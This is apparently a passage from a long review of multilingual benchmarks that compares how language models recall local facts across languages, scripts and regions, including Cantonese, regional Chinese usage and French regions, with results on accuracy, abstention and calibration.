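| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +5.6 | +4.7 | +11.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | +2.7 | +3.6 | +9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +1.0 | +1.1 | +6.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −1.1 | −1.0 | +6.8 |
| Gemma 3-27B | −4.0 | −4.7 | +1.4 |
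| Llama 3.1-70B | −10.1 | −7.6 | −0.3 |

In every row, models do relatively better in the original language on locally documented facts. Even Llama 3.1-70B, which scores 10 points higher in English on universal questions, scores barely higher in English on these.

One explanation is that a model recalls a fact more easily in the language it learned the fact in. Another is that translation damaged the questions. GPT-5.5 translated them, and nobody checked all the translations. Language and linguistics is the largest subject in INCLUDE-2.0, with 28,000 questions, and some of these, such as a question about Persian spelling, may make no sense in English. Gemini's 5.6-point advantage on region-agnostic questions looks like a sign of such damage, because there is little reason for Gemini to know less physics in English. Damage could explain the larger advantage on local facts only if it were worse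 for those questions, and names of dishes and instruments are probably harder to translate than physics. Romanou and colleagues accept that translation quality could produce the pattern. ECLeKTic and the Masked Advantage study, covered in the section on the same fact in two languages, examine more closely whether language blocks access to a fact.

For the open-weight models, the main problem seems to be the language itself. Romanou and colleagues took the questions each model answered correctly in English and measured the share it got wrong in the original language. For Llama 3.1-8B, this share was 57.5% for region-specific questions and 54.2% for region-agnostic ones. The two figures differed by at most 5.8 points for any model, so most of these failures would have happened whatever the question was about. Larger open-weight models scored higher overall, but there was no reliable sign that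 size narrowed the gap between English and the original language.

### Questions that models miss in both languages

If a model fails a question in both languages, the natural conclusion is that it never learned the fact. Romanou and colleagues call a question "knowledge-dark" when the tested models, taken together, do no better than chance on it in either language. Of the questions on fixed local facts, whether widely or locally documented, 13.6% are dark. They are heavily concentrated in a few countries:

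| Country | Questions on fixed local facts | Share that is dark |
|---|---|---|
| Ghana | 5,708 | 34.2% |
| Nigeria | 8,406 | 30.0% |
| Ethiopia | 2,013 | 25.3% |
| Iran | 7,175 | 16.8% |
| Kenya | 2,189 | 15.2% |

Qatar, Israel and Hungary also exceed 30%, but on fewer than 260 questions each.

Missing knowledge is a plausible cause in Ghana and Nigeria. One reason for caution is that GPT-5.5 translated the Nigerian questions into English, including 1,663 in Obolo and 1,395 in Tyap, languages with very little text. If it mistranslated a question, models would fail in both languages for a reason other than missing knowledge. The comparison with English is therefore least reliable for languages with little text, although it would be especially useful there.

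Second, many dark questions have scores significantly below chance, including about half of those in Ghana and nearly nine in ten in Qatar. To do worse than blind guessing by this much, models have to favour the same wrong option. This could come from a false belief that many models share or from a mistake in the answer key.

### One ranking for 91 languages

The model with the best overall score may not be the best choice for a service in a particular language. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the best overall score and came first in 55 of the 91 languages, but other models beat it in the remaining 36. In Maithili, spoken in India and Nepal, it scored 37.1%, while the much smaller Gemma 3-12B scored 47.1%.

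The figure of 36 overstates the problem, though, because only eight of the differences were statistically significant. In Turkish, GPT-5.5 scored 94.8% and Gemini 94.3%, a difference too small to matter. In Oromo, a major language of Ethiopia, the small Gemma 3-4B scored highest, with 27.0% against Gemini's 23.3%. Both scores are about what guessing would give, so none of the tested models could do the exam in Oromo. The order of models was much the same in most languages.

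The scores also don't support a ranking of languages or countries, and Romanou and colleagues warn against making one. Each country's questions come from its own exams, which vary in subject and difficulty. For example, Gemini scored 31.7% on the 350 Galician questions, barely above chance. Because Galician is close to Portuguese, this suggests something odd about the questions more than a failure to understand the language.

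### Short answers in nine languages

Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering*, tested what models write when they have no options to choose from. Their test, KoLasSimpleQA, covers Arabic, Chinese, Czech, Hungarian, Korean, Russian, Serbian, Thai and Vietnamese. It uses the grades of correct, incorrect and not attempted from the English SimpleQA. (A separate Chinese SimpleQA belongs to the next section.)

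To find local facts, Jiang and colleagues looked for Wikipedia articles with no links to articles on the same subject in other languages. They treated these as language-specific, and the articles with the most such links as general knowledge. GPT-4o then extracted facts and wrote questions, and native speakers answered them without seeing the reference answer. The researchers kept a question only if the native speakers' answers confirmed the reference, which left 1,306 general questions and 841 language-specific ones. For example, a general question asks for the capital of Lombardy, and a language-specific one asks which city the Vietnamese commune of Đăk Rơ Wa is in.

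The gap between general and language-specific questions is far larger than in INCLUDE-2.0. GPT-4o answered 89.9% of the general questions correctly but only 34.2% of the language-specific ones. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, fell from 91.1% to 30.5%. Part of the reason is that the test offers no answer options to recognise or guess from, and it uses only the most linked articles and the unlinked ones, leaving out those in between.

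The three grades give information that exam scores leave out. The table gives results on the language-specific questions, averaged over the nine languages. The last column takes one point off for each wrong answer, a simple version of the penalties discussed in the theory section.

| Model | Correct | Not attempted | Incorrect | Score per 100 questions, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.2% | 19.1% | 46.7% | −13 |
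| DeepSeek-R1 | 30.5% | 2.0% | 67.5% | −37 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 23.1% | 3.9% | 73.0% | −50 |
| o1-mini | 15.7% | 42.3% | 42.0% | −26 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 13.4% | 56.6% | 30.0% | −17 |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 answered roughly the same number of questions correctly, but DeepSeek-R1 gave false answers to two-thirds of the questions and GPT-4o to just under half. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, was right less than half as often as DeepSeek-R1 but scored well above it once false answers were penalized. Under that penalty, all five models would have scored higher by declining every question.

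These error rates are probably higher than the same models would produce in normal use, because the instructions asked for a "best guess" and a confidence score. Being told to guess is less of an excuse for inaccurate confidence scores. Jiang and colleagues grouped the answers into ten bands by stated confidence and averaged the distance between confidence and actual accuracy across the bands. Over all the models, the average distance was 13 percentage points on general questions and 50 on language-specific ones. Because accuracy was so low, an error of 50 points must come mostly from overconfidence. Even DeepSeek-R1, which was among the best, was off by 33 points. The models' stated confidence was therefore fairly useful on general questions, such as those about Lombardy, but badly misleading on language-specific ones, such as those about Đăk Rơ Wa.

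Most of the failures look like missing knowledge. DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B write out their reasoning before they answer, and Jiang and colleagues checked whether the right answer appeared anywhere in it. It often did when the models failed on general questions, but much less often when they failed on language-specific ones. Translating the questions into English tended to help with general knowledge but not with language-specific facts, where models usually did better in the original language. INCLUDE-2.0 also found that English is least useful for the most local facts.

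The drop occurred even in languages with a large amount of text. GPT-4o answered 52% of the language-specific questions correctly in Vietnamese but only 21% in Chinese and 21% in Russian, two of the languages with the most text in the set. These figures can't be used to rank the languages, since unlinked articles in a very large Wikipedia may be more obscure, and the Russian set has only 57 such questions. They fit the distinction between a low-resource language and a thinly documented place. The developer's home market may also matter. DeepSeek-R1 answered 52% of the Chinese language-specific questions correctly, more than twice GPT-4o's share, but did worse than GPT-4o in most of the other languages.

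Every fact in KoLasSimpleQA has a supporting Wikipedia article in at least one language, and developers almost always train on Wikipedia. The same models would probably have known even fewer of the facts that appear only in meeting minutes or on plaques, because those are less well documented. The models tested are now old (GPT-4o dates from 2024), and current models would very likely do better on both kinds of question. Yandex's Russian tests provide newer short-answer results. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 83.2% on WikiWebFacts, but that set deliberately avoids obscure facts, so it can't replace the language-specific half of KoLasSimpleQA.

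### Regional knowledge within France

*CARTE* (Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,132 multiple-choice questions in French about France's 13 metropolitan regions, so it can be used to study local documentation while the language stays the same. One question asks which industry was unusually common among mid-sized firms around the town of Oyonnax in 2011; the answer is plastics. Each question has one correct answer, three wrong ones and a fifth option, "Je ne sais pas" ("I don't know").

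Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions from French public documents. Volunteers reviewed a quarter of the original 4,354 questions and judged 88.8% of those correct. Another model, Claude Opus 5, screened the rest. Reviewers also rechecked 190 questions that more than nine in ten of the open-weight models had failed. They removed 41 of these, over a fifth, usually because sources disagreed or more than one answer was defensible. This suggests that some of the apparent difficulty of any test of obscure facts comes from errors in the test.

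Of the 32 open-weight models, all with 30 billion parameters or fewer, the French-built Luciole-23B scored highest, at about 76%. It scored 89% on questions about France as a whole, 81% on the Paris region and 65% on Centre-Val de Loire, a largely rural region south-west of Paris. Most other models showed a similar pattern. French is among the languages with the most text available, so a shortage of French text can't explain why models score higher on the Paris region than on Centre-Val de Loire. French training also didn't guarantee a high score. For example, Alibaba's multilingual Qwen3.5-9B scored 72%, slightly more than the similarly sized Luciole-8B, which scored 70%.

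Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored much higher, at about 95%, and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, reached about 85%. Almeida Carneiro and colleagues point out that some of Gemini's lead may come from familiarity, because an earlier Gemini model wrote the questions. Even so, a strong recent model appears to know most of this material. That may be because French regional facts are better documented than they seem. The questions came from public repositories, and some of the answers are easy to find in English. For example, the answer to one question in the hard group is Corsica, described as a territory annexed in 1768 that kept Italian in its notarial records into the nineteenth century.

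Multiple-choice tests don't measure abstention, and the "Je ne sais pas" option didn't fix that. Llama 3.1-8B chose it on 0.5% of questions and was wrong on 32%. Luciole-23B chose it on 3.1% and was wrong on about 21%. The scoring counted "Je ne sais pas" as a wrong answer, so the models had no reason to choose it. The open-weight models also didn't write replies; Almeida Carneiro and colleagues took the letter to which each model gave the highest probability as its answer. Claire-7B and CroissantLLM, two of the models that chose "Je ne sais pas" most often, scored around 21%, about what random choice among five letters would give. They picked the option on roughly 15% of questions, probably because they were choosing more or less at random.

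## Tests within Chinese: Mandarin, Cantonese and regional usage

CARTE kept the language constant and varied the region. That is harder in Chinese, because a question about Hong Kong can differ from one about Beijing in script, vocabulary and grammar as well as subject. A low score can therefore have several causes. In this section, hallucination means a false statement about the world. Only Chinese SimpleQA measures it directly, while the other tests mostly offer answer options or ask for a single word.

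### Recall of facts in standard Chinese

Researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba (He et al.) released Chinese SimpleQA in 2024. It has 3,000 short questions on six topics, including Chinese culture. A language model wrote 10,000 candidate questions from encyclopedias and similar text, and two people separately looked up the answers to those that passed automatic checks. The researchers also removed every question that four strong models all answered correctly, so the remaining questions are fairly hard and models would score higher on an ordinary mix.

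| Model | Correct | Not attempted | Incorrect | Score per 100 questions, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 63.8% | 12.2% | 24.0% | 40 |
| Doubao-pro-32k | 61.9% | 10.3% | 27.8% | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 59.3% | 1.4% | 39.3% | 20 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 58.7% | 7.4% | 33.9% | 25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.2% | 27.4% | 26.4% | 20 |
| GPT-4 | 45.4% | 8.4% | 46.2% | −1 |

The last column subtracts one point for each wrong answer, as in the KoLasSimpleQA table. GPT-4o got 13 points more right than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but also 13 points more wrong, so they are level after the penalty.

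The models ranked differently on the English SimpleQA. Doubao-pro, from the Chinese company ByteDance, ranked 12th in English and 2nd in Chinese, while OpenAI's GPT-4 fell from 3rd to 9th. The scores by topic help explain this. OpenAI's o1-preview had a higher harmonic-mean score than Doubao on five of the six topics, but on Chinese culture it scored 46 to Doubao's 62. It scored 72 on science questions, which were also in Chinese, so its low score on Chinese culture seems to reflect gaps in its knowledge of the subject rather than trouble reading the language.

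He and colleagues also asked the models to state their confidence. Every model they tested was overconfident when it gave a confidence above 50%. Larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones from the same family, and calibration improved steadily across Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. Most models also recalled facts less well after post-training, and the score of one small Chinese model, Baichuan2-7B, fell by 47%. This fits Naboulsi's finding that fabricated citations rose after post-training.

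Google search results removed most of the differences between models. GPT-4o's lead over Qwen2.5-3B fell from 42.4 points to 9.3. But the people who checked the questions had to find at least two web sources for every answer, so search was bound to work well. It would help much less with poorly documented local facts, such as the opening date of the Tsing Shek library.

All of these scores are now out of date. Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) observe in *CantoneseLLM v2* that the largest current models come close to full marks on many tests of a single language or country, including CARTE. Today's leading models would probably do much better on Chinese SimpleQA too, but some of the improvement would be hard to interpret because the questions and answers have been online since 2024 and could be in the training text.

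### Knowing Hong Kong and knowing Cantonese

The first large exam collections in Traditional characters, such as TMMLU+ (2024), came from Taiwan. In *Measuring Hong Kong Massive Multi-Task Language Understanding*, Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built a Hong Kong counterpart called HKMMLU. It has 26,698 multiple-choice questions in 66 subjects. Many of the questions come from school exams and civic quizzes. Of the 20 models they tested, DeepSeek-V3 scored highest with 74.8%, followed by GPT-4o with 70.3%.

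Only 14,912 of the questions belong to subjects specific to Hong Kong, so the 74.8% score doesn't measure knowledge of the city. Another 30.6% of the test comes from TMMLU+, without its Taiwan-related questions and with the characters converted to Hong Kong forms. This overlap may partly explain why a version of Meta's Llama 3 70B with extra training on Taiwanese text scored 67%, compared with 59% for the original.

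In a smaller but more informative experiment, Cao and colleagues gave 100 questions specific to Hong Kong to 24 local people with a post-secondary education. The residents averaged 57.9% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 57.0%, so the model did about as well as educated residents, and neither did very well. On the questions written in Cantonese, the residents scored 63.4% and the model 59.2%, which Cao and colleagues take as a sign that the model understands Cantonese poorly. But the percentages imply that only about 27 questions were in Cantonese, so the residents' lead amounts to roughly one question.

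HKCanto-Eval, which Cheng and colleagues released in 2025, does more to separate knowledge of Cantonese from knowledge of Hong Kong. One part contains the 14,042 MMLU questions in English and in a machine translation into Cantonese. These questions are not about Hong Kong, so a lower score in Cantonese suggests that the model handles the language less well or that the translation is bad. Another part has 277 questions about everyday life and culture in Hong Kong, which mostly test local knowledge.

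| Model | MMLU in English | MMLU in Cantonese | Hong Kong culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.8% | 80.3% | 77.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.0% | 81.5% | 71.7% |
| CLLM 34B | 75.9% | 69.9% | 72.5% |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 76.1% | 68.5% | 67.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 76.4% | 68.4% | 57.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.0% | 56.4% | 45.6% |

Across all 23 models, the average drop from English to Cantonese was 7.5 points. The drop was much smaller for the best models than for the small ones.

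Google's Gemma 2 27B and the Chinese model Yi 1.5 34B score almost the same on MMLU in both languages, but Yi scores more than 10 points higher on Hong Kong culture. Models with similar skill in Cantonese can therefore differ widely in how accurate they are about Hong Kong. CLLM 34B is Yi 1.5 34B trained further on about 400 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text related to Hong Kong. That training added about 5 points on culture but only 1.4 on MMLU in Cantonese, so it seems to have improved factual knowledge more than language skills.

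One of the culture questions asks about the origin of the Demae Itcho instant noodles sold in Hong Kong. While 94% of human respondents answered correctly, only two of the 23 models did. Random guessing among four options would have given about six correct answers, so many of the models probably shared the same false belief, as models seem to on some of the "knowledge-dark" questions in INCLUDE-2.0.

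Models also read Cantonese much better than they write it. Cao and colleagues had their 20 models translate sentences between Cantonese and Mandarin, and scored the overlap with reference translations out of 100. The average was 61 for translation into Mandarin and 37 into Cantonese. A model may therefore understand a Cantonese question but reply in something close to Mandarin. Such a reply would be poor for some purposes but could still be factually correct.

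Translated tests have the same weakness in Cantonese as in other languages. Yue-Benchmark, an earlier Cantonese test, consists largely of questions from four existing collections. Cheng and colleagues object that one of these leans towards American culture and another towards mainland Chinese exams. Cao and colleagues make a similar complaint about HKCanto-Eval, where translated MMLU questions make up 78.4% of the multiple-choice items. Their complaint is fair for the overall score alone, but much weaker if the culture score is kept separate.

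### What further training on Cantonese changed

Several of the same researchers went on to train CantoneseLLM v2, a pair of open-weight models that reason and answer in Cantonese. Cheng and colleagues started from two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters. They found little Cantonese text online. They searched thirteen years of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found 477,298 distinct Cantonese documents, of which 31,505 were good enough to keep. Cantonese web pages supplied only 5.4% of the 784 million tokens in the first stage of training. Much of the rest was formal written Chinese, English or web fiction.

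The researchers then trained the models in several stages. After the first, they restored the models' ability to follow instructions by adding the difference in weights between Qwen's chat model and its base model. The later stages taught the models to reason in Cantonese. The table gives scores on HKCanto-Eval.

| Model and stage | MMLU in Cantonese | Hong Kong culture | Average of all five parts |
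|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, original | 76.7% | 57.9% | 67.4% |
| 8B after the early stages | 77.0% | 66.7% | 69.5% |
| 8B, final | 69.7% | 58.3% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3 30B, original | 82.5% | 68.7% | 76.3% |
| 30B after the early stages | 80.3% | 70.2% | 74.4% |
| 30B, final | 76.2% | 65.1% | 73.2% |

The early stages raised the 8B model's culture score by almost 9 points and barely changed its score on MMLU in Cantonese. As with CLLM, training on text about Hong Kong mostly improved the model's knowledge of Hong Kong. The larger model gained less than 2 points, or about four questions, perhaps because it had already learned more of the material.

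The later stages undid most of this. There were no long examples of reasoning written in Cantonese, so the researchers relied mainly on machine translations, many of them short. The 8B model often stopped reasoning altogether, and the 30B model sometimes repeated itself until it reached its length limit. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers only if the reasoning was in the right language and script, fixed much of this. The final 30B model reasons in Cantonese, but it scores below the original Qwen3 model on every part of HKCanto-Eval, so the original is the better choice for someone who only wants correct answers about Hong Kong.

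Multiple-choice tests grade only the answer, so their scores don't show the problem that the training was meant to fix. In one arithmetic problem about eggs, both 8B models that Cheng and colleagues compared reached the right answer, 18 dollars, while reasoning in Simplified characters. Simplified script uses 只 for both "only" and the counting word for eggs, which Traditional script writes as 隻.

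A language gap also appeared on mathematics problems that require no knowledge of Hong Kong. Partway through training, the 30B model solved 63% of a set of problems in English and 38% of the same problems in a Cantonese translation, though some of the translations may have been faulty.

These moderate-sized models are well behind the leading ones, but the original Qwen3 30B scores slightly higher on MMLU in Cantonese than GPT-4o did in 2024. On Hong Kong culture, it scores about 9 points lower. The test settings differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that models of this size have caught up faster in reading Cantonese than in knowing about Hong Kong.

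### The same question in Traditional and Simplified characters

Script does not seem to be the main obstacle on HKMMLU. Cao and colleagues had GPT-4o convert the whole test into Simplified Chinese, and the average score fell only from 57.0% to 56.7%. The largest drop was in the social sciences, at 1.3 points. They suggest that facts about Hong Kong appear mostly in Traditional characters in training text. If so, this would be a weaker version of the pattern in INCLUDE-2.0, where the original language helped most with local facts.

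Script had a much larger effect when the answer was a word. Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Bias*, collected 110 things that have different names in mainland China and Taiwan. They gave 11 models a definition in either Simplified or Traditional characters and asked for the word, 15 times for each term. For a spiky yellow tropical fruit described in Traditional characters, the correct answer was 鳳梨 (*fengli*), the Taiwanese word for pineapple. They graded the mainland word, 菠蘿 (*boluo*), as "misaligned" and anything else as incorrect. Alibaba's Qwen-1.5 named the pineapple correctly in Simplified Chinese but answered "papaya" in Traditional Chinese.

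When the question was in Traditional characters, the models used the mainland form at least three times out of 15 for an average of 37.5 of the 110 terms. They used the Taiwanese form for an average of only 4.4 terms when the question was in Simplified characters. Ten of the 11 models were also correct significantly more often in Simplified Chinese. The exception was Breeze, a model made for Traditional Chinese.

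For GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, however, the share of incorrect answers was about the same in both scripts. They recognised the item equally well in both, but then used the mainland word for it. Lyu and colleagues link this to word counts in nine large text collections. For the terms where models tended to use the wrong region's word, the mainland word was relatively common even in the Traditional Chinese collections.

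A reply of 菠蘿 names the right fruit, so it isn't false. Using another region's term matters more with institutions. Models often gave the mainland term for "tourism bureau", 旅游局, instead of the Taiwanese 觀光局, and someone searching for a Taiwanese office under the mainland name could end up in the wrong place.

The pineapple example also shows why script is a poor guide to region, because people in Hong Kong write in Traditional characters but call the fruit 菠蘿. For a reader in Tsing Shek, the "misaligned" answer would be right and the "correct" one would sound Taiwanese. Lyu and colleagues leave Hong Kong and Macau to later work, so their figures apply only to the contrast between the mainland and Taiwan. Models also do not favour the mainland in everything. When the same researchers asked them to choose a job candidate from a list of mainland and Taiwanese names, most picked Taiwanese names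 more often.

### Local expressions in five regions

*RegioZH* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares mainland China, Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and Malaysia in a single test. Local annotators wrote 2,607 questions about expressions from these regions, and three linguists checked them. Each question quotes something a person might say and asks which replies show that the listener understood or misunderstood it.

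In one of them, a friend recalls going to a *kopitiam* (a Southeast Asian coffee shop) as a child and always having a cup of 踢球. 踢球 literally means "kick a ball", but in Malaysia and Singapore it can also mean Milo, a chocolate malt drink. One possible reply is "Same here, I loved Milo peng", meaning iced Milo. Another teases the friend for playing football in a coffee shop. The model has to identify the second reply as the misunderstanding.

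RegioZH tests whether a model can interpret local expressions, not whether it can recall facts. A model could know the history of Milo and still fail this question, and a correct answer doesn't show that the model knows local facts such as when a library in Singapore opened.

More than one reply can be right, and a model scores only if it selects all the right replies and no others. Random guessing would score about 7%. The second column of figures below averages the three models with the best overall scores, DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-30B.

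| Region | All 11 models | Three strongest models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 60.9% | 78.4% | 83.4% |
| Mainland China | 58.1% | 76.3% | 85.6% |
| Malaysia | 54.2% | 68.8% | 78.1% |
| Hong Kong | 39.4% | 69.5% | 81.5% |
| Singapore | 31.5% | 45.6% | 79.5% |

Hong Kong's low average comes largely from the weaker models. SEA-LION-27B, built for Southeast Asian languages, scored 74% on Taiwan but 8.5% on Hong Kong, which is close to guessing. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 80.8% on Hong Kong, about the same as people. On Singapore, by contrast, even the best model, GPT-5.1, scored only 57.7%. None of the 11 models is among the leading models of late 2026, so the gap could well be smaller now.

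Part of the difference between regions comes from the questions. It is harder to select exactly the right set when several replies belong in it, and the regions differ in how often that happens. When Zheng and colleagues adjusted for this, the gap between Taiwan and Singapore shrank from 29 points to 19, and Hong Kong fell below Singapore. (Their adjustment starts from an average of 45.3% for Hong Kong instead of the 39.4% in their main results, so the new order of the bottom two is uncertain.)

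### Noticing a local word without understanding it

A model might fail on 踢球 because it ignores the word or because it misinterprets it. Zheng and colleagues examined attention, the mechanism that determines how much each word in a text influences the model's processing of the others. They left out Hong Kong because almost every word of a Cantonese sentence would count as local.

In GLM-4-32B, a Chinese open-weight model, local words in the Singapore questions drew more attention than those in the Taiwan questions. Yet the model gave the right answer an average probability of only 7.5% for Singapore, against 34.1% for Taiwan. Attention is weak evidence on its own, because a word can draw it for many reasons. The explanations that the researchers requested from the model are more informative. In 60% of GLM's wrong answers on Singapore, its explanation misread or left out at least one local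 word. In about half of its wrong answers on mainland questions, it explained every local word correctly, so there it often failed to combine the words' meanings into the right answer.

The models could also be very confident when wrong. Zheng and colleagues calculated the probability that a model gave to every possible set of options. On Singapore questions, the set that Qwen3-30B rated most likely had an average probability of 79% but was right 6% of the time. Flattening the probabilities with a setting called temperature reduced the gap between probability and accuracy from 73 points to 59, but did not change the model's choices. When Qwen wrote out its answers in the usual way, it got 36.5% of the Singapore questions right, so the calculation does not reflect the answers a user would see, and the 79% is not a fair measure of how sure Qwen would sound in conversation.

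The models had learned some regional usage that they did not apply until prompted. Telling a model to answer as an expert in regional Chinese raised accuracy in 20 of the 25 combinations of model and region that Zheng and colleagues tried. The average gain was about 4 points for Hong Kong, Malaysia and Singapore, which leaves most of Singapore's gap in place. A clue about the region may help a model choose between two meanings it has already learned.

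Code-switching could provide the same kind of clue. In Singapore and Malaysia, where people often mix English or Malay words into Chinese, models did better on questions with more mixing. In mainland China and Taiwan they did worse. When Zheng and colleagues analysed these four regions together, the effect was close to zero and statistically unreliable, so this is a hint at most. (The section on mixed-language questions covers experiments with other language pairs.)

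### Script, vocabulary, missing facts or answer format

Converting the Hong Kong questions to Simplified characters lowered accuracy from 10.2% to 8.1%, or by about 11 questions out of roughly 520. Zheng and colleagues call this reduction substantial, but it is not statistically significant after their own correction for multiple tests. The starting score also matches that of a single small model, SeaLLMs-v3-7B, which scored barely above chance on the Hong Kong questions. Conversion made almost no difference for Taiwan. Together with the results on HKMMLU, this makes it unlikely that script explains most of the errors.

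Vocabulary and grammar are more likely than script to explain Hong Kong's low scores on RegioZH. The researchers measured the distance between sentences from different regions in GLM's internal representations, where values near zero mean that the model represents the sentences alike. Informal Hong Kong sentences were 1.22 away from those of the other regions. Converting them to Simplified characters reduced the distance to 0.75, and also rewriting them in the formal standard reduced it to 0.11. Wording therefore sets Hong Kong apart more than script does, although a small distance doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

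Wording cannot explain every error, because some questions require knowledge of how a place works. For example, the Hong Kong government allocates subsidised flats by ballot. Ministral-3-14B, from the French company Mistral, understood from a question about these flats that they were cheaper than private ones, but it rejected a correct reply and falsely stated that the government does not use a ballot to sell them. Results on HKMMLU are also consistent with gaps in local knowledge. Asking models to reason step by step raised the average score slightly in science and mathematics but lowered it by 5 points in the humanities, where more of the questions concern Hong Kong. Reasoning can help a model solve a sum, but it cannot supply the name of a politician the model has never come across.

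Missing facts would also help explain why models do better on Taiwan than on Hong Kong, even though both places use Traditional characters. When Cheng and colleagues screened recent web pages in Traditional script for CantoneseLLM v2, they classed 49% as centred on Taiwan and 15% as centred on Hong Kong.

The answer format affects the size of all these gaps. RegioZH gives no credit for a set that is only partly right, so a small misunderstanding can score the same as total failure. After one stage of its training, the 30B CantoneseLLM dropped from 89% to 77% on 84 questions about Hong Kong law because 29 of its replies no longer began with the letter of an option, though it still had the legal knowledge. But format can't easily explain why the same model does well on one region and badly on another when it answers in the same way.

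The most likely cause of an error therefore depends on the task. An error on a local expression like 踢球 most likely comes from misinterpreting the word. If a model gets the opening date of the Tsing Shek library wrong, it most likely never learned the date, and changing the script or rewording the question in Mandarin would probably not help.

### Hokkien, Wu and China's other languages

Wang and colleagues found little sign that small open-weight models from Chinese developers handle China's languages other than Mandarin better than Western models do. They compared six Chinese and four Western models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, on up to 21 languages and variants. One experiment measured how well a model predicts the same text in English and in another language, and a second tested reading comprehension. Both groups did well and badly in nearly the same languages, with a correlation of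 0.93. The Chinese models were better at Mandarin, but otherwise origin made little difference. The Chinese models handled French and German well, yet sometimes failed to identify Kazakh or Uyghur, which minorities in China speak. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers everywhere are trying to do well on the same international tests.

Large models may differ. For example, DeepSeek-V3.1 beat GPT-5.1 by 19 points on Hong Kong expressions in RegioZH. Still, the fact that a model was made in China gives little reason to expect more than good Mandarin.

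There is very little evidence for Hokkien or for Wu, the variety spoken in and around Shanghai. Wang and colleagues included Cantonese in only one of their three experiments and left out Hokkien and Wu. None of the other tests in this section has a part devoted to either. RegioZH does include Hokkien words that Mandarin speakers in Southeast Asia have borrowed. The *peng* in "Milo peng" is Hokkien for "ice", and *kopi po* is a weak coffee, from the Hokkien for "thin", but Qwen3-30B explained *kopi po* as a strong black coffee.

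A few borrowed words are too little evidence to estimate how often models get facts wrong in Hokkien, and there is no evidence for Wu. Cantonese scores are a poor substitute because models have probably been trained on far less written Hokkien than written Cantonese.

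## The same fact in two languages: is the knowledge missing or out of reach?

If a model gets the opening date of the Tsing Shek library wrong in English, it may never have learned the date, or it may have learned it from the Chinese minutes but be unable to recall it when asked in English. Testers try to tell these cases apart by asking the same question in different languages and checking whether each answer is right. If the model gives the correct year, 1987, in Chinese but answers 1992 in English, it has probably learned the date but can't recall it in English. If it is wrong in both languages, it probably never learned the date.

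Hallucination again means a false statement about the world, but most of the tests in this section only count right and wrong answers.

*BertaQA* (2024) asked models the same questions in Basque and English. A version of Llama 2 with extra Basque training did better on local topics in Basque and on global topics in English. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues, 2025) used 10,000 facts about countries in 13 languages and found that models often recall a fact in one language but miss it in another. The paired translations in INCLUDE-2.0 allow the same comparison. In all of these tests, however, the training text may contain the fact in both languages, so a model that answers correctly in both may have learned the fact separately in each rather than transferred it from one to the other.

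### Facts that only one Wikipedia covers

Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025), in *ECLEKTIC*, tried to rule this out by choosing facts that the model had probably been trained on in only one language. They looked for articles that existed in only one of 12 Wikipedias in July 2023 and had at least 100 views that year. Of the 12, for example, only the German Wikipedia had an article on Tobias Meister, the actor who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German. A language model wrote questions from the articles. Human annotators then discarded questions that weren't about something local and added missing context, so that a Hebrew question about "Survivor" became one about the Israeli version. This left 384 questions, each in all 12 languages.

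The test's overall score is the share of cases in which the model is right in both the fact's original language and the question's language. Its transfer score is how often the model is right in the question's language, counting only facts it gets right in the original language. Dividing the overall score by the transfer score therefore gives the model's accuracy in the original language, which is the first column of figures here.

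| Model | Right in the original language | Transfer score | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 64% | 65.0% | 41.6% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 67.0% | 38.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 60.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 40.3% | 8.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12% | 23.5% | 2.8% |

Out of 100 cases, Gemini 2.0 Pro fails 36 because it is wrong even in the original language. It fails another 22 because it knows the fact in the original language but gets it wrong in another. Missing knowledge therefore causes more failures than poor transfer between languages, even for facts that have their own Wikipedia article.

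Larger models mostly improve by knowing more. When Goldman and colleagues compared seven sizes of Qwen 2.5, the transfer score rose quickly up to 14 billion parameters, but a fivefold increase beyond that added only about 7 points. The overall score kept rising with almost every increase in size.

Facts carry over more easily between languages that share a script. Gemini 2.0 Pro carried only 23.5% of the Portuguese facts it knew into Japanese, but all of the German ones into Indonesian. The German figure is rough because it is based on only 16 questions, but results for Indonesian were about as good as those for the European languages in general, although it shares only an alphabet with them. Names probably explain much of this, since "Tobias Meister" looks the same in German and Indonesian. To use a fact from Chinese minutes in English, a model has to carry it from one script to another.

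The researchers also gave Gemini 2.0 Flash hints. Its overall score was 34.5% without help and 35.3% with a general hint to use knowledge from other languages. Naming the right language raised it to 41.4%, and adding the title of the article raised it to 47.4%, though a title can give the answer away, as it would for Tobias Meister. When the prompt contained the text of the article, still in its original language, the score was 94.3%. The model could therefore read and translate these facts very well, and its difficulty was in recalling them. (*Where's Waldo?* (2026) also finds that the language of the question matters little when documents in one language simply lack the fact, but matters a lot when documents conflict, which a later section covers.)

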